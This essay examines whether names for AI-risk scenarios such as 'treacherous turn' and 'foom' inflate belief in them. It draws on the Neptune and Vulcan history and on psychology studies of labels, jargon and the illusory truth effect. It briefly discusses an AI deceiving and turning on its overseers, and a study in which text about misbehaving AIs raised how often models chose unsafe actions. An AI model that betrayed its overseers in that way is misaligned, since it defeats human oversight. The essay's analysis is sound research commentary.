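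The word "after" is stronger evidence. In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege discussed a sentence saying that Prussia and Austria quarreled after the separation of Schleswig-Holstein from Denmark. He thought that someone who believed the separation never happened would regard the sentence as neither true nor false. "After the treacherous turn" likewise takes for granted that the turn happens, unless an "if" or an obviously imaginary setting has already introduced it. Since writers on AI risk often describe imaginary settings, the surrounding paragraph matters more than the phrase.

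The choice of noun can make a hypothetical event seem real as much as the definite article can. When Bostrom wrote "We may call the phenomenon the treacherous turn", a reader could take "the" to mean only "the one I have just described". "Phenomenon" is harder to excuse, because people ordinarily use it for something that somebody has observed.

The table shows what a speaker's words presuppose, not how much they raise listeners' credence. Only experiments can measure that, and psychologists have directly compared "the" with "a".

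### Neptune and Vulcan

"Treacherous turn" is a general name in Mill's sense. The University of Washington's *Mill*, a summary of his theory, explains that a speaker can truly apply such a name to each of an indefinite number of things. "Dragon" is also a general name, and its meaning does not depend on there being any dragons. A name for one particular thing that nobody has seen is a harder case, because names of individuals seem to need an individual to refer to.

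In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke wrote that if the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anybody saw it, he did so by describing it as the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. From the naming alone, he could know only that if one planet caused the irregularities, that planet was Neptune. Gareth Evans made a similar point by introducing the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. A person who learns this name knows that Julius invented the zip if any one person did, and she can understand the name even if nobody invented the zip alone.

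Kripke was right to say "if", because astronomers agreed on the name Neptune only after they had found the planet. But Le Verrier predicted two unseen planets by the same method, and other astronomers searched for both.

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The observations might have been faulty, gravity might have worked differently at such distances, or an unknown planet might have been pulling on it. Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be and sent his results to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on September 23, 1846, and searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, who suggested comparing the sky with a recent star chart. In less than an hour they found an object missing from the chart, within one degree of the predicted position. Two nights later Galle wrote to Le Verrier that the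 planet whose position he had computed really existed. Le Verrier had been writing about this planet for months before observers confirmed its existence.

A description can be partly wrong and still lead people to the right object. Le Verrier's led astronomers to Neptune, although he had overestimated its distance from the Sun. Without any description, people can see an object and not recognize it, as Galileo did when he recorded Neptune in 1612 and 1613 and took it for a star. James Challis, searching for the planet from Cambridge, saw it twice in August 1846 but failed to recognize it because he had no up-to-date chart.

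In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The excess is 43 arcseconds per century, which would take about three million years to add up to a full circle. Le Verrier thought the cause was either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a belt of asteroids. That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited and questioned him, and believed his story despite disliking his equipment. In January 1860 Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet called Vulcan, a name Jacques Babinet had suggested in 1846. He calculated that it went around the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours.

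Emmanuel Liais, an astronomer working in Brazil, replied that he had been watching the Sun at the same moment through a telescope twice as powerful and had seen no planet. Other amateurs sent Le Verrier reports of dots, some of them years old, and he kept revising the orbit to fit them. He announced dates on which Vulcan would cross the Sun, and when it failed to appear he revised the orbit again. During an eclipse in 1878, two experienced astronomers each reported two unknown objects near the Sun, but none of the positions matched, and a rival said they had seen ordinary stars. Astronomers went on searching at eclipses until 1908. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit exactly, without an extra planet.

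There is little evidence that the name "Vulcan" was responsible for the half-century search for the planet. Observers had reported dark objects crossing the Sun as early as 1611, long before anyone proposed the name. The reports after 1860 followed an announcement by the man who had predicted Neptune. His earlier success was a good reason to take him seriously, so it was not unreasonable for an astronomer in 1860 to think, mistakenly, that Vulcan probably existed. Nobody can now separate the influence of the name from that of his reputation.

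Naming the planet Vulcan did not stop people from disputing its existence. The name let Liais and later skeptics say clearly what they were denying, and those who searched for Vulcan during eclipses evidently thought the question was still open. The International Astronomical Union has since reserved the name "vulcanoid" for asteroids that may orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury, although astronomers have not found any.

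A search can also turn up something that only looks like confirmation. Percival Lowell looked for a "Planet X" to explain what seemed to be further irregularities in the orbits of the giant planets. Clyde Tombaugh's discovery of Pluto in 1930 appeared to prove Lowell right. But in 1978 astronomers discovered a moon orbiting Pluto, which allowed them to estimate Pluto's mass. It was much too small to have the effects Lowell had attributed to Planet X. A researcher looking for signs of a treacherous turn who catches an AI in a lie should likewise check whether what she has found could do what the hypothesis requires.

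### Two different mistakes

People who believed in the planet Vulcan mistook a possible thing for an actual one. Matter does exist, but the scientists Whitehead criticized confused a simplified model of matter with matter itself. Writers use "reification" for both mistakes, but the difference affects what critics of AI scenarios can claim.

Someone who speaks of foom as if it were already on its way has mistaken a possible event for a settled one. Adding "if it happens" corrects that mistake. A person who thinks foom will never happen can still confuse a model with reality by assuming that ability is a single quantity, like temperature, and that people disagree only about how fast it will rise. Adding "if it happens" doesn't correct this assumption, because "if foom happens" still implies that ability is a single quantity. Correcting it requires explaining what the model leaves out, such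 as abilities that improve at different speeds or depend on slow experiments in the physical world.

Treating a merely possible event as settled means giving it too high a probability, but confusing a model with reality can make the probability too high or too low. A person who forgets about everything outside a simple model of foom may overlook obstacles, such as a shortage of computer chips, and become too confident that it will happen. But someone who equates the treacherous turn with Bostrom's story about electrodes may find the story silly and think the catastrophe less likely than they should, although the definition also covers much less exotic ways for an AI to betray its overseers.

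### Why scientists name things before they find them

Scientists would find it much harder to organize a search for something they had not observed if they refused to name it. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle to account for energy that seemed to vanish in a form of radioactive decay. Enrico Fermi later called it the neutrino, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 and insisted that it implied no hypothesis about what genes were made of. Biologists used the word for decades before they learned that genes are made of DNA.

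Whitehead thought that refusing to consider an idea was dangerous too. Newton rejected the wave theory of light because it did not seem to explain why objects cast sharp shadows, but physicists later found that they needed waves. Whitehead remarked that nearly all really new ideas "have a certain aspect of foolishness" at first. Laughing at "foom" because of how it sounds is therefore a weak argument against it.

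These successes show that naming something before finding it can be good practice, but not that named things usually turn out to exist. Chemists once named phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, and physicists named the ether, a medium supposed to carry light. Neither turned out to exist. Nobody has made a complete list of the things scientists have posited and named, and the successes are easier to remember because people still use the words. James Mill gave a more modest reason for naming things. There are far too many combinations of ideas to name them all, he wrote, so people choose the ones they find most important to talk about.

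Another difference is that Neptune and the neutrino were proposed to explain puzzling measurements, while the treacherous turn does not explain any measurement. Le Verrier also calculated where to look for Neptune and published dates on which people could check for Vulcan, but the definition of the treacherous turn gives no date. This makes the scenario harder to test, so people have fewer chances to correct a mistaken belief in it, whether or not the name caused the belief.

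### When a classification changes what it classifies

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term *looping effect* for the way people can change in response to being classified, so that experts then have to revise the classification. This can happen because people can learn how others classify them, whereas Le Verrier's announcement of Vulcan had no effect on how Mercury moved. One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients and therapists learned what to expect, and the typical number of personalities in a patient rose from two or three to more than a dozen. The classification had helped to shape the patients' distress, which was real throughout.

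Naming an AI scenario could change people's behavior in ways that make the scenario more or less likely. Engineers who have learned about the treacherous turn might reduce its likelihood by building better tests and keeping dangerous systems contained. Companies that hear "foom" might race to achieve it first, making it more likely. In both cases the probability itself changes, so a reader who adjusts her credence is responding to a real difference.

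AI systems could also be part of the loop, because they are trained on what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch and had them choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31%, and adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%, but made no difference on scenarios they did not cover. After further training for helpfulness and safety, the model trained on them chose unsafe actions less often than the ordinary one. The experiment varied whole documents and did not isolate the effect of names, so it is only weak evidence that a phrase like "treacherous turn" could help bring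 about what it describes.

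## Experiments on labels and explanation

Psychologists have run experiments on label effects, or how a name alone changes people's judgments. Most of these experiments concern odd behavior or illness, and none of those below used an AI scenario. They are still the most direct evidence on step 3 of the critics' argument, the claim that something feels more established to people who know a name for it.

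### Depathapy

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and a chorus applauds him, though he has only restated the question in grander words. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether ordinary people also find this kind of explanation satisfying.

The researchers wrote short stories about people who behave strangely. In one, a colleague jokes that Randy should take an expensive painting from the office because nobody else ever looks at it, and Randy takes it. Half of the readers learned that Randy has a tendency to imitate other people and obey their commands. The other half learned that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The researchers had made up the word and used it in all four of their stories, although each story was about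 a different kind of behavior. In the first experiment, 160 American adults each read one story and rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 to 7.

The average rating was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it, a moderate effect given how widely the ratings varied. A randomly chosen reader of the named version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen reader of the unnamed version about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the name had no effect.

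The name also changed other answers. Readers who saw it blamed Randy less (4.55 against 5.40), thought his behavior was more biological (4.08 against 3.50), and agreed more that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause (4.21 against 3.73). But they were not significantly more likely to believe that experts recognize the disorder (4.59 against 4.24) or that a doctor had diagnosed Randy. The experiment therefore gives little support to the most natural defense of these readers, which is that they took the name as a sign that specialists had studied the problem. With only 80 people in each group, though, it could have missed a small effect.

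The second experiment, with another 160 people, tested whether the name has an effect only because it leads readers to think the tendency is a proper condition. This time both versions mentioned a condition "defined by" the tendency. Ratings were still higher with the name, at 4.39 against 3.58 without it.

In the third experiment, both versions described a condition that "causes" the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. The published averages are 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, but the second figure is probably a misprint. The paper's statistical tests imply about 4.3, which would mean the name had no advantage at all. Giffin and colleagues concluded that a name suggests a hidden cause and adds nothing once the text states that one exists.

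### A hidden cause or a familiar kind

In *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, which takes its title from the original paper, Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022) repeated that paper's first experiment in Russian with 314 people, most of them students. Readers again found the explanation more satisfying when it included the name. The name accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 7% in the original.

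Two results did not replicate. The Russian readers who saw the name were no more likely to believe that everyone with the tendency shares symptoms, or that they share a cause. The second failure is a problem for the theory that names work by suggesting a common cause. Aslanov and colleagues proposed instead that readers infer from the name "Depathapy" that they are dealing with a disease, and then use what they already know about diseases to fill in what the story leaves out.

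To test this, the researchers had 133 other students read a story and then recall it a week later. Only 5 of the 68 who had seen the word "Depathapy" mentioned it. Yet 72% of those 68 described the behavior as an illness, compared with 25% of those who had read the story without the name. Some supplied a real diagnosis, such as kleptomania. The name had apparently led them to classify the behavior, and they remembered the classification after forgetting the name. It is less clear whether their satisfaction with the explanation lasted. The difference after a week was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that it had faded.

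If this account is right, the effect of a name depends on what kind of thing it sounds like. "Depathapy" sounds like a diagnosis. "Treacherous turn" sounds like a betrayal by a person, so readers might assume that the AI, like a traitor, has a secret plan, though the AI in Bostrom's story about the electrodes never had one. What readers would assume from "foom" is hard to predict.

### Technical words in poor explanations

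A name may matter much more to people who have heard little else about the event. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read a circular explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed, which said little more than that crushing it can produce light. Adding technical phrases about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves made people more satisfied with the explanation, though they did not find it any easier to understand. Across three such topics, added jargon raised the average rating from about 2.8 to 3.5.

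When an explanation was complete, giving each step between cause and effect, adding jargon did not change how satisfying people found it, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the technical words fill it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect as real ones, so participants could not have been relying on knowing what the words meant.

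These results suggest that both sides of the argument over Turner's post could be right, but about different readers. Someone who has heard only the phrase "sharp left turn" and a one-line summary has an explanation full of gaps, and the phrase may seem to fill them. The reader Greenblatt had in mind, who has followed a full argument, should get little extra from the name.

The experiments also tested a remedy, which was to have people try to write their own explanations. Afterward, their satisfaction with the circular explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. This supports one researcher's proposal to ask people for an example whenever they use a suggestive term, because they then have to find out how much they can explain.

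### Names that other people use

"Depathapy" was new to everyone who read it, but specialists in AI risk have used "foom" for years. *Label entrenchment*, which is how widely people think a community uses a label, has its own effect.

In *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020) wrote a story about a psychiatrist, John, whose patient wrongly believes that parasites might infect him. John asks two colleagues why the patient has these symptoms, and one replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, the colleagues have found that this is the accepted name among mental health experts. In the other, they have found no record of the problem and have made up the name themselves. Both versions state that nothing else is known about perreptophobia, so the reply is equally uninformative in each. But the 361 people in the first experiment thought it answered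 John's question better when experts used the name.

In a second experiment, with 360 people, some of the stories stated that the symptoms occurred together by accident and had no common cause. Even in these stories, common use of a label made the explanation seem better and made readers more inclined to believe in a common cause.

The researchers also tested mental health professionals (201, according to their poster). The professionals generally rated empty explanations poorly but still preferred the commonly used names. The evidence for this preference is weak, since a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if common use had no effect. The preference also disappeared when the experiment drew the professionals' attention to the difference between the two versions, whereas laypeople's preference remained. Experts may be able to correct for the influence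 of a familiar name once they notice it.

Two of the three researchers had already found the same effect in four earlier experiments, which were not limited to psychiatry. In one, a group of experts had defined the uncommon name and the character who heard the explanation was also an expert, but participants still rated the explanation lower than one with a common name. In two of the four, most participants could not report that common use had influenced them. The researchers suggest that people rely on common names because communities often have useful knowledge about the things they name. The habit misleads people only when the community has no useful knowledge beyond the name.

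The story about John states that the experts know nothing else, so anyone who gives them credit for more is making a mistake. A reader of arguments about AI will find it difficult to tell whether she is making the same mistake. No one tells her that the people who use the term "the treacherous turn" know nothing else, and they do have arguments, whatever their quality.

The names of AI scenarios are also common only within a fairly small community, which outsiders may distrust. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) reports four experiments on a similar situation among American partisans. Participants rated a circular explanation as more informative if a political community used the name in it than if no community did, even when that community was the opposing party. Both Democrats and Republicans found the explanations more persuasive when their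 own side used the name. The published summary doesn't say how large these differences were. By analogy, someone who distrusts AI safety researchers might still take "foom" a little more seriously after learning that they all use the word.

### "The" broken headlight

Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni tested whether the word "the", which presupposes that a thing exists, affects what eyewitnesses report. As Loftus (1975) describes, they showed 100 students a short film of a multi-car accident and then gave them 22 questions. Three asked about things that were in the film, and three about things that were not. Half of the students read questions like "Did you see a broken headlight?", and the others read "Did you see the broken headlight?" Students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing things that were not in the film and less likely to answer that they did not know.

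This is closer to reification than the ratings of Randy's story are, because the students came to believe in things that did not exist. But they had a reason to trust the question. Its writer had presumably watched the film carefully, so a student with a hazy memory could reasonably take "the" as a hint. Writers who refer to "the treacherous turn" have not seen one, so a reader who takes "the" as a hint there is relying on knowledge that nobody has.

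Experiments this old also call for caution. In 1974, Loftus and a colleague found that people who had watched a film of a car accident gave higher estimates of the cars' speed when asked about cars that "smashed into" each other rather than "hit" each other. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tried to reproduce this with 1,204 people and found no overall difference, even between "smashed" and the much milder "contacted". Their experiments varied the verb, not the article, so the headlight result may still be sound.

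### What people notice about names

The people who could not report the influence of common use were affected by a name without knowing it. The opposite can also happen. On December 26, 2022, China's health authorities changed the official name of COVID-19 from "novel coronavirus pneumonia" to "novel coronavirus infection", partly to calm the public. For *Does the name of a disease matter?*, Han and Gu (2025) began a survey a week later and analyzed 744 responses. About 65% of the people they asked to compare the two names said the old one sounded more serious.

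Earlier in the survey, however, each person had answered questions about the disease under just one of the names. On a seven-point scale, people rated its effect on their health at an average of 4.20 under the old name and 4.21 under the new one, and the difficulty of recovering at 4.13 under both. The name did seem to matter among people who had caught the disease but did not know anyone in the hospital with it. Those who had felt very ill rated it as less serious under the new name, while those who had hardly felt ill rated it as more serious.

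Most people in China had three years' experience of COVID-19 by then, so they could not learn much from a new word. A name for an event that nobody has experienced might have more influence. Still, the survey shows that people can notice a clear difference between two names without judging what they name differently. Arguments about whether "foom" sounds silly or alarming rely on the same kind of comparison, so they are poor evidence of how the word affects beliefs. AI researchers who say that a name misled them, or that names don't affect them, could also be mistaken.

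### After people drop a name

The blogger whales wanted names for ideas to be disposable. That would work only if dropping a name also removed its effects, and Foroni and Rothbart (2012) found in *Abandoning a label doesn't make it disappear* that those effects are not so easy to remove.

Researchers showed 121 students a row of nine silhouettes of women, from very thin to very heavy, and asked how similar various pairs were. For some of the students, they then divided the row into three sections labeled "anorexic", "normal" and "obese". These students then judged two silhouettes with the same label to be more alike than before, and two with different labels to be less alike. When the researchers showed the row without labels after a break of about ten minutes, the effect was weaker but still present. Students in a control group, who never saw the labels, did not change their judgments.

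Before the last round, some students also read that the labels were not valid and that doctors would never base a treatment on them. They said afterwards that they accepted this, but the labels still affected their judgments as much as they affected those of students who had not read it.

The experiment measured similarity, not belief that something exists, and ten minutes is a short time. The labels also appeared together with lines dividing the row, so the words may not account for the whole effect. The closest parallel in AI is probably takeoff speed, a continuum that people divide into "slow" and "fast". By Christiano's definition, two futures with almost the same economic growth could fall on opposite sides of the line, and people who have learned the two words might think of them as very different. Foroni and Rothbart's result suggests that giving up the words would only partly correct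 this.

### From satisfaction to probability

Together, these experiments give reasonable support to step 3. Adding a name can make an explanation more satisfying and make a pattern of behavior look like a definite condition. Most of the experiments did not measure the probability that something will happen, which is the subject of step 4. Randy had already taken the painting, and a reader could think that "Depathapy" explains this very well without expecting him to take another. Giffin and colleagues mentioned judgments of probability as a topic for later research.

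Some of their questions asked how likely another person with the same tendency would be to act as Randy did, and naming the tendency raised the average answer from 4.29 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale. Aslanov and colleagues found the same effect, including after a week. But this is a conditional judgment, like the claim that a hostile AI would turn on its overseers if it became strong enough. It is not an estimate of how many such people or AIs there will be.

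The researchers also asked how likely Randy was to have obeyed commands five years earlier and to obey them five years later. The combined average was 5.57 with the name and 5.55 without it. In the second experiment, the name raised this average slightly, from 5.27 to 5.65, but the Russian replication found no significant difference.

In one study, medical names made ailments seem more serious but less common. Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, gave 52 Canadian students either the everyday or the medical names of various ailments, such as "impotence" or "erectile dysfunction disorder". For eight ailments whose medical names had only recently come into popular use, the medical name raised the average rating of seriousness from 3.77 to 4.95 out of 10. The students also estimated how many out of 1,000 people their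 age would have each ailment in the next year. Their average estimate was 122 when they saw the everyday name and 68 when they saw the medical one.

Eight conditions with long-familiar medical names, such as "myocardial infarction" for a heart attack, did not seem more serious when the medical name was used. A technical name may therefore have most of its effect while people are still forming a view of what it refers to, as most of the public still is with the AI scenarios. The study was small, and it compared one name with another instead of comparing a name with no name. But it gives a reason not to assume that whatever makes a danger seem graver also makes it seem more likely. A student who has just learned the term "treacherous turn" might come to think of it as terrible but very rare.

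Only one of these studies, *Label matters* (Kulwicka, Rusowicz and Gasiorowska, 2025), asked for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. Its three experiments, with more than 3,700 American and British participants in total, described a person who sleeps badly, feels tired and guilty, and can no longer concentrate on books. In some versions the person wondered what was going on, and in others whether it might be depression. In the rest, a doctor diagnosed either a "medical condition" or depression. Participants then estimated the probability that the person had depression. The table gives their average estimates, which the researchers adjusted for participants' answers about whether the person had a medical condition.

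| Experiment | Person wonders, no name | Person wonders about "depression" | Doctor diagnoses a "medical condition" | Doctor diagnoses "depression" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 74% | 77% | 83% |
| 2 | 79% | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 77% |

When only the person used the word, it did not significantly change the estimate in any of the three experiments. When a doctor used it, the estimate rose by between 3 and 5 percentage points. This rise is not purely an effect of the label, because a doctor's diagnosis is good evidence that someone has depression. The diagnosis added surprisingly little, probably because the description had already convinced most participants and left little room for their estimates to rise.

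The third experiment, which described either a man or a woman, had one exception that the researchers had not predicted. For the woman, the word raised the estimate by about 2.5 points whether or not a doctor had used it.

Someone who wonders whether she might have depression is using the name with a hedge, like a careful writer who says that a treacherous turn might happen. In most of these comparisons, a hedged name from a person with no special authority barely changed participants' probability estimates. But the participants already knew that depression exists and is common, and only had to decide whether one person had it. Critics expect a name to do the most harm when people estimate the chance of something that has never happened, which these participants did not have to do.

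## Experiments on repetition, fluency and perceived truth

Most participants in the experiments on labels met a name once, in a single short story, while people who read about AI risk may meet the same few names for years. Psychologists have studied repetition since the 1970s and found that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. A lot of evidence supports this *illusory truth effect*, but the experiments repeat statements, not names like "the sharp left turn".

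### How much repetition adds

The research began with *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino. They asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, then held two more sessions at two-week intervals. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the effect, gives a true example, that a Malaysian man jailed for drunkenness has his wife jailed with him, and a false one, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. People became more inclined to call the repeated statements true, whether they were true or false. Their ratings of the other statements did not change.

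A participant who had grown more confident in the statement about divorce by the third session had learned nothing about divorce in the meantime. The researchers had chosen which statements to repeat, so the repetition was not evidence for any of them. Step 5 of the critics' argument describes this kind of unjustified rise in confidence.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues combined the results of 51 experiments. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. Comparing ratings of the same statements before and after repetition showed a smaller increase of 0.39 standard deviations.

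*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimated effect of repetition on perceived truth from 0.57 to 0.37 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.30 to 0.44.

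An effect of 0.37 is small. If we compared one person's average rating of repeated statements with another person's average rating of new ones, the first would be higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect on probabilities is harder to judge because these ratings are not credences. For illustration, if people's credences in a claim had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations would be between 5 and 6 points. A shift of that size could matter to someone who started at 2%, but would hardly matter to someone who started at 50%.

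Each additional repetition seems to increase perceived truth by less. According to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*, researchers have tested up to 27 exposures and found the largest gain at the second encounter and only small gains after that. If names work the same way, a researcher who has read "foom" thousands of times may not be much more affected than a student who has read it twice.

### Knowledge and plausibility

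Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer, as shown by a knowledge test after the main experiment. They concluded that people sometimes judge a statement by how easily it reads, even when they know enough to reject it.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes how this happens. Fazio and colleagues proposed a model in which ease of reading takes priority over knowledge, while a rival model gives knowledge priority. Both fit the older data about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 people favored the rival model. The disagreement has limited importance for AI scenarios, because readers can know good arguments on either side but can't know whether a treacherous turn will happen the way they can know the answer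 to a trivia question.

Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2018 that repetition did not make very implausible statements seem truer, and Ye and colleagues also describe the effect as unreliable for such statements. In 2019 Fazio, Rand and Pennycook replied that repetition raises belief in statements at every level of plausibility, but that rating scales can hide the change at the extremes.

Suppose that repetition raises everyone's confidence in a statement by the same small amount. In the middle of a six-point scale, many people will be close enough to the next point to change their answer. But if the statement is absurd, nearly everyone will be so far below the second-lowest point that they still choose the lowest. A review, *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024), also concludes that repetition increases belief in implausible claims. Someone who finds foom ridiculous could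 therefore become slightly less sure that it won't happen without changing their answer in a survey.

### What weakens the effect

The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement, and on whether they learn that it is false. The table gives averages, in standard deviations, from Ye and colleagues and their supplement. A negative number means people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

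| Condition | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statement the first time | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task the first time, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| People judged whether it was true the first time | 0.10 |
| Nothing indicated whether the statement was true | 0.43 |
| A phrase such as "it is unlikely that" came before it | 0.01 |
| A label marked it as false or disputed | 0.27 |
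| People found out afterward that it was false | −0.90 |
| The statements were headlines | 0.17 |
| More than a week passed before the test | 0.25 |

These averages come from different studies, which also differed in other ways. The three rows about phrases, labels and later corrections are the least certain, because each summarizes ten results or fewer.

General warnings did little to reduce the effect. It was 0.34 when experimenters told people before the first reading that some statements might be false and 0.44 when they did not, but this difference disappeared once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. Asking people to judge each statement for themselves worked much better. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, likewise found no effect when people focused on accuracy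 at the first encounter. This protection may not last, since Ye and colleagues describe research in which it wore off after about two days.

This gives some reason to expect that a skeptical seminar, where people argue about a scenario when they first hear of it, would produce less unjustified belief than a podcast that mentions the scenario in passing. It also suggests that hedges are useful. But the hedge in these experiments, "it is unlikely that", meant that the claim was probably false, while "hypothetical", the word plex used in defining the treacherous turn, means only that the event hasn't happened.

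Repetition also did not reliably make headlines phrased as questions seem more true. A post titled "Will there be a sharp left turn?" may therefore raise belief less than one titled "The coming sharp left turn", even if both contain the same arguments.

### Why familiar statements seem true

The leading explanation of the illusory truth effect is *fluency*, the ease with which people read, pronounce or recall something. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If this is right, other ways of making a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims* (McLennan, 2023) describes how people gave higher truth ratings to statements in colors that stood out clearly from the background, and found the rhyming "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies".

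Ye and colleagues cite research in which participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood, and repetition then made statements seem less true to them.

Judging truth by fluency is often sensible. Bahník (2016), in *Processing fluency and judgment*, explains that people probably encounter true statements more often than false ones, so a statement that feels familiar is more likely than average to be true. Fluency misleads people when it comes from something irrelevant, such as a clear font, but they can discount it when they know its source. For example, when judging how common a surname is, they disregard the ease of reading "Bush", which they know from a famous person, and "Stone", which is an ordinary word.

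Someone who reads AI forums every day knows why "treacherous turn" comes to mind so easily, and she may discount the feeling in the same way. "Sharp left turn" is easy to read even for a newcomer because people use the phrase when they talk about driving. Like "Stone", it has an obvious source of fluency unrelated to the question. Discounting is harder for someone who has heard "foom" in several conversations and forgotten all of them, because people who misremember where they got an idea can't correct for its source. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports a study in which repeated information felt to people like something they had known beforehand.

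In the laboratory, fluency from repetition did not help people tell true statements from false ones. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between repetition's effect on perceived truth for true statements (0.46) and for false ones (0.33). Outside the laboratory, people don't repeat ideas at random, so the familiarity of a phrase, like the existence of a name, can be some evidence of truth.

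Some psychologists prefer a second explanation, the *referential theory*, in which people judge whether a statement is true by whether its ideas are connected coherently in their memory. Reading "the Nile flows northward" strengthens a connection between the river and a direction, so the sentence seems truer the next time. Fluency and connections in memory could both play a part, but the two theories make different predictions when only part of a statement is familiar.

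### Easy names and perceived danger

Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, found that people considered things safer when their names were easy to pronounce. This is a problem for critics who think that familiar names make catastrophes more frightening.

In their first study, 20 students imagined reading food labels and rated ten made-up additives from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful). All the names had twelve letters, but half were fairly easy to pronounce, such as "Magnalroxate", and half were hard, such as "Hnegripitrom". Additives with hard names averaged 4.12, and those with easy names averaged 3.70. In a second study, with 15 students, the gap was larger, at 4.76 against 3.68. These students also rated the additives with hard names as newer, and this perceived novelty statistically accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm.

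A third study tested whether people simply dislike whatever is hard to read. Song and Schwarz asked 35 students to imagine choosing rides at an amusement park. Some students wanted to avoid rides that would make them sick, and they rated rides with names like "Vaiveahtoishi" as riskier than those with names like "Chunta" (4.35 against 3.02). Others wanted excitement, and they expected the rides with hard-to-pronounce names to be more adventurous (4.04 against 3.06). Dislike would not explain the second result, since adventure was what these students wanted. Song and Schwarz concluded that difficult names make things seem unfamiliar, and that unfamiliar things seem risky.

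By this reasoning, a short word like "foom" would make a catastrophe seem less dangerous, and repeating the word would make it seem safer still. The critics could still be right that a name makes the catastrophe seem more likely, since someone may become more confident that an event will happen while worrying about it less. But the prediction conflicts with the idea that a catchy name makes a danger seem greater in every respect.

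The studies were small and used few names. Five hard-to-pronounce names can differ from five easy ones in many other ways, and "Hnegripitrom" might sound sinister for reasons other than its difficulty. Bahník and Vranka (2017) therefore tested many more names in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*.

In one of their studies, 572 people each rated ten names from a pool of ten original additive names and 50 newly invented ones. This time the names supposedly belonged to poisons or medicines from a laboratory's archives. As in the original research, people rated the original names as more harmful when they were harder to pronounce, but the new names showed no clear relationship between pronunciation and harm. In another study, 186 people in the Czech Republic rated a selection of the ten original names and 40 new ones, once more presented as food additives. Ease of pronunciation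 again predicted lower harm ratings for the original names, with a slope of −0.15, but the slope for the new names was −0.03, not clearly different from zero.

In a final study, Bahník and Vranka found the effect with new names only when the harder-to-pronounce names were also longer. In the Czech study, hard-to-pronounce names still seemed more novel, whether they were original or new. The results therefore supported the first half of Song and Schwarz's explanation, but not their claim that novelty makes things seem more dangerous.

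Bahník and Vranka originally thought that an easy, familiar-sounding name might make a criminal seem more dangerous. People hear the names of harmless food additives more often than those of harmful ones, but the criminals they hear named in the news are especially dangerous. AI catastrophes are more like the criminals, because people hear their names mainly in warnings. The researchers tested the idea with criminals and with cities in a war zone, but later studies did not confirm some early signs of a reversed effect.

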